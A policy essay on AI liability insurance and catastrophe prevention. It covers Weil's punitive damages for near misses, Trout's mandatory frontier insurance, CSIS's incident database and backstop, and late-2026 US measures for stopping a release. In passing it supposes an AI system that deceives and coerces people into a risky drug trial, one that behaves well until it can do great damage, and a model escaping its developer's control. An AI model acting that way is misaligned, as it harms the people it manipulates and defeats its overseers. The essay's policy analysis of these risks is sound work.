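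Lenders mainly want to protect their collateral. A bank that finances a data centre wants it insured against fire, but that insurance doesn't compensate third parties harmed by the model. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so once a disaster has bankrupted the company, they lose nothing more if it gets worse.

### A precaution that isn't worth buying

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. The developer owns only $10 billion, so it can lose no more than that.

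| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss with it | $50 million | $5 million |
| Value of the precaution | $50 million | $5 million |

The precaution is worth $30 million more to society than it costs, but buying it would leave the developer itself $15 million worse off. It would pay for itself only if the developer stood to lose at least $40 billion.

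A richer company has the same problem with larger disasters. A developer with the $131 billion that Anthropic reportedly has on hand would bear the whole $100 billion loss, so it would buy the precaution. But if the possible harm were $1 trillion, halving a 0.1% chance of it would be worth $500 million to society and only $65.5 million to the developer, so the developer would turn down a $100 million precaution.

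### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Weil, a law professor, imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a trial of a risky drug. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

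0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

The court therefore adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. No developer could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, but a large one could pay this award, so the threat would affect its decisions beforehand.

The punitive damages would be 200 times the ordinary damages. American courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples, and they normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures should change these rules. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. The right award would be $200 million if the true chance was 0.02%, and $20 billion if it was 2%. Weil replies that every safety policy relies on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

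The proposal also needs enough near misses. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the limit would be $10 trillion with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but $100 billion with only ten. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce no near misses.

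Weil would also make developers insure their models, with requirements that rise with the models' dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or persuaded investors to provide enough money to self-insure. Insurers would then have a film underwriter's power over developers that could not self-insure. The law would also have to cover testing if it is to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

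Weil's two ideas, punitive damages and required insurance, may not work together everywhere. Some states, including California, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. Unless lawmakers changed that rule, insurers there would owe nothing for the part of an award that reflects the risk of catastrophe, and would have little reason to look for that risk.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout warns that a badly designed requirement would achieve very little. If Congress made many developers and deployers buy $100 million of general AI cover, insurers would probably compete for the business, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and wait for claims to learn what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves through captive insurers, which they own.

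Trout would require a different kind of policy:

- Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy it.
- It would cover specific catastrophes, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and the insurer could not exclude them.
- Its limit would be about $2 billion or more.
- The insurer would need a strong financial rating, and a captive that insured only its parent company would not count.

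Insurers do not sell anything like this. After talking to some of them, Trout expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit each year. A typical cyber policy costs no more than 0.5% of its limit. At 6%, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million a year. Trout thinks the market would probably fail for policies much larger than that.

The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. It could threaten to make insurers create a *joint underwriting association* if they didn't, a pool in which many companies share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them. Either insurer would probably have a monopoly, so it could pay for safety research without worrying that a competitor would use the results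 to undercut it.

In the $100 billion example, a $2 billion policy would not be enough to justify the $20 million precaution. If the insurer paid the first $2 billion and the developer the next $10 billion, the precaution would be worth $6 million to the two of them together. The policy would have to be about $30 billion for the precaution to be worth its cost.

The policy could still help in other ways. At 6%, the premium would be $120 million a year, so a 17% discount would cover the cost of the precaution. An insurer that saved only $1 million a year in expected claims would not normally offer such a discount, but it might if the precaution also made the risk much less uncertain. The insurer could also make the precaution a condition of cover. This would matter most if the developer was overconfident or racing a competitor. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay much closer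 attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

Trout's review of past disasters suggests that insurers price risks they have thought of, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, but do badly with disasters they haven't imagined. Before September 11, 2001, they had not allowed for terrorism on that scale, and afterwards affordable cover became scarce. Trout therefore suggests making the AI insurer search systematically for new threats. That is sensible, although no search would find every threat.

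### Data, verifiers and a government backstop

CSIS would leave insurance voluntary and try to make AI risks easier to insure. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to run a database of AI incidents. Part of the database would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has operated since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year. It removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment, so they have less reason to keep quiet.

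Companies are less likely to volunteer a report that could lead to a large lawsuit. CSIS therefore proposes a law requiring them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It argues that reports of AI incidents are mostly safer to share than reports of software flaws, because an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that a model invented a medical code. But a report describing a working jailbreak could be very useful to an attacker, so the database of reports would have to keep some details secret.

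The incident database would show how often harm occurs, but an insurer also needs to know whether a particular customer is careful. CSIS recommends leaving that to *independent verification organisations*, private bodies licensed by the government to check AI systems against published standards. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea and paid for the CSIS paper, so the paper's recommendation is not independent.

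According to CSIS, Weil objects that developers would choose and pay these verifiers, just as banks chose and paid credit rating agencies. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas a government would license the verifiers and could forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. That overstates the difference, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had some authority over the agencies even before the 2008 crash. A verifier without shares in a developer would still have a reason to be lenient, because it would want the developer to hire it again. Licensing would help only if the government could punish verifiers for lenient checking.

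Finally, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop, a government promise to pay for losses too large for insurers. The structure would resemble the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents. CSIS cites a sketch from AIUC's July 2026 report, with about $500 million of private cover and then an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion and the government paid the rest, a $100 billion accident would cost:

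- Private insurers: $0.5 billion
- AI developers together: $20 billion
- The government: $79.5 billion

A precaution that halved a 0.1% chance of that accident would save insurers and developers together about $10 million a year, so they would not spend $20 million on it. The government would save about $40 million. It could require the precaution by law, or charge developers for the backstop and give a discount to those that took the precaution.

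In this example the backstop has an expected cost of $79.5 million a year, even in years without an accident, although CSIS says it would cost nothing if it never had to pay. Weil opposes the Price-Anderson approach because it limits what developers owe. That limit makes sense if the goal is to compensate victims, but Weil wants developers to bear the risk so that they work harder to prevent a catastrophe. Weil argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for an AI system of any capability.

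Congress would also have to define when the backstop applied. Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck for damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because they considered it an act of war. The $1.4 billion dispute lasted until a settlement in January 2024. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be, and which official decides.

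### Would direct rules work better?

Schwarcz and Wolff, the critics of cyber insurance, prefer direct regulation and think regulators should require standard incident reports. AIUC's co-authors support a voluntary database. Both sides think insurers need the data, but they disagree about whether companies will provide it willingly. The evidence from cyber insurance favours a legal duty to report, at least for serious incidents.

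Trout replies that a government agency would also struggle to assess frontier models, since most of the experts work for the developers. An insurer could still require specific safeguards and charge by easily measured factors such as the number of users, so a developer would pay more to deploy a risky model widely. This is a reasonable defence of crude pricing, but, as in cyber insurance, premiums set this way would not reward a developer for being more careful.

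Direct rules and insurance can work together. Car insurers, for example, lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout accepts that strong private regulation might discourage the government from building its own expertise, and leaves the question open.

### Incumbents, foreign developers and open weights

The largest developers could afford a $120 million premium, but it could ruin a start-up. Trout would limit the requirement to frontier AI, and says that any cover required of smaller companies could depend on their level of activity. This would protect most start-ups, but not one that was about to catch up with the leading developers.

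A mutual could make that worse, because its members would help decide whether a new competitor got insurance. The law could let any qualified developer join on the same terms and appeal to a regulator if the mutual refused. Trout believes banning captives would also help smaller companies. If the largest developers could insure themselves, the others would have to find cover without them.

Insurers might also lobby for weaker liability laws to reduce the claims they pay. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of the insurance lobby's influence. A monopoly insurer poses a subtler risk. Courts in negligence cases often ask whether the defendant followed normal industry practice, so an insurer that covered every developer could reduce claims by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout and Weil both favour *strict liability*,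 under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Developers might also move to a country that does not require insurance. They could still be sued in the countries where their models caused harm, but Weil concedes that victims would struggle to collect from a company with no assets in their country. Treaties in which countries agreed to enforce each other's judgments would help, but China and the United States may not sign one. In the meantime, a government could forbid domestic cloud hosts from running uninsured models. This would restrict business users more easily than it would restrict someone running a downloaded model at home.

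Models with *open weights*, whose internal numbers anyone can download, are especially hard to insure. The developer can't recall the copies, and other people can remove the safeguards. A one-year claims-made policy could expire while thousands of copies remain in use, so an insurer would need to charge up front for many years of possible harm. It might reasonably refuse, and an insurance requirement could then amount to a ban on the most capable open models. A legislature that wanted such a ban should probably debate it openly.

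Weil also describes an indirect harm that insurance would miss. An open model might help competitors catch up, and another developer might then rush out a dangerous product. A victim could sue the company that rushed, but not the one that released the open model.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

Even with Trout's $2 billion limit, the insurer would lose the same amount whether an accident cost $3 billion or $3 trillion, so a precaution that kept the smaller accident from becoming the larger one would save the insurer nothing.

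If a catastrophe killed most people, there might be no court to order payment and no insurer left to make it. Weil accepts that punitive damages would not prevent such a catastrophe if near misses turned out to be rare. In that case, Weil says, governments may need to require a regulator's approval before each AI system is released, as they do for new drugs. That is a strong argument against relying on insurance alone, because nobody will know how common near misses are until some have happened.

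### Who can stop a release in late 2026?

The non-insurance measures in force or under discussion mostly leave the decision with the developer.

| Measure | Status | Who does the checking | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | An auditor the company hires | The company |
| Illinois and New York laws | Enacted | Outside auditors without a state licence | The developer, whatever the audit finds |
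| Connecticut's pilot | Due to start in July 2027 | A state-licensed verifier, if the company volunteers | The company |
| Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft | Published for discussion in June 2026 | A federally licensed verifier | The developer, which risks fines if it breaks the rules |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A proposal that Anthropic is revising | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A judge, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
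| Weil's or Trout's insurance requirement | Academic proposals | An insurer | The insurer, if the government enforces the law |

Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the accord, an outside auditor should verify each company's safety controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should review the auditor's reports (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs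 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could release several models before the first report arrived.

A June 2026 executive order also provides for a federal review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the final order allows only 30. Being able to examine a model does not by itself let the government block it, but the government has other tools. CSIS notes that the Trump administration has used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

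Illinois and New York require frontier developers to get outside audits, but CSIS notes that neither state sets standards for the auditors' independence or attaches legal consequences to the results. Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which could give insurers some of the data they lack.

Connecticut will license up to five verifiers. A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would go further by having courts presume that a verified company was not liable for the kind of harm the verifier had checked. This would give developers a reason to get verified, but it could weaken insurance as a check, because an insurer has less to lose from a careless verifier if victims are less likely to win.

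Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed requiring large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day, or $365 million if it lasted all year. That would be a serious penalty for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for the rule to apply, but would matter much less to the richest developers.

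Anthropic's draft bill deals more directly with stopping a release, but the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, and the developer could not make the evaluator's fee depend on the result. A judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether to block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

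Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after similar complaints from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft.

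The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. If a model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in harm, that harm is well above the draft's $1 billion threshold, but a judge might not consider a 0.1% chance imminent. An insurer could refuse to cover the same model without proving anything to a court.
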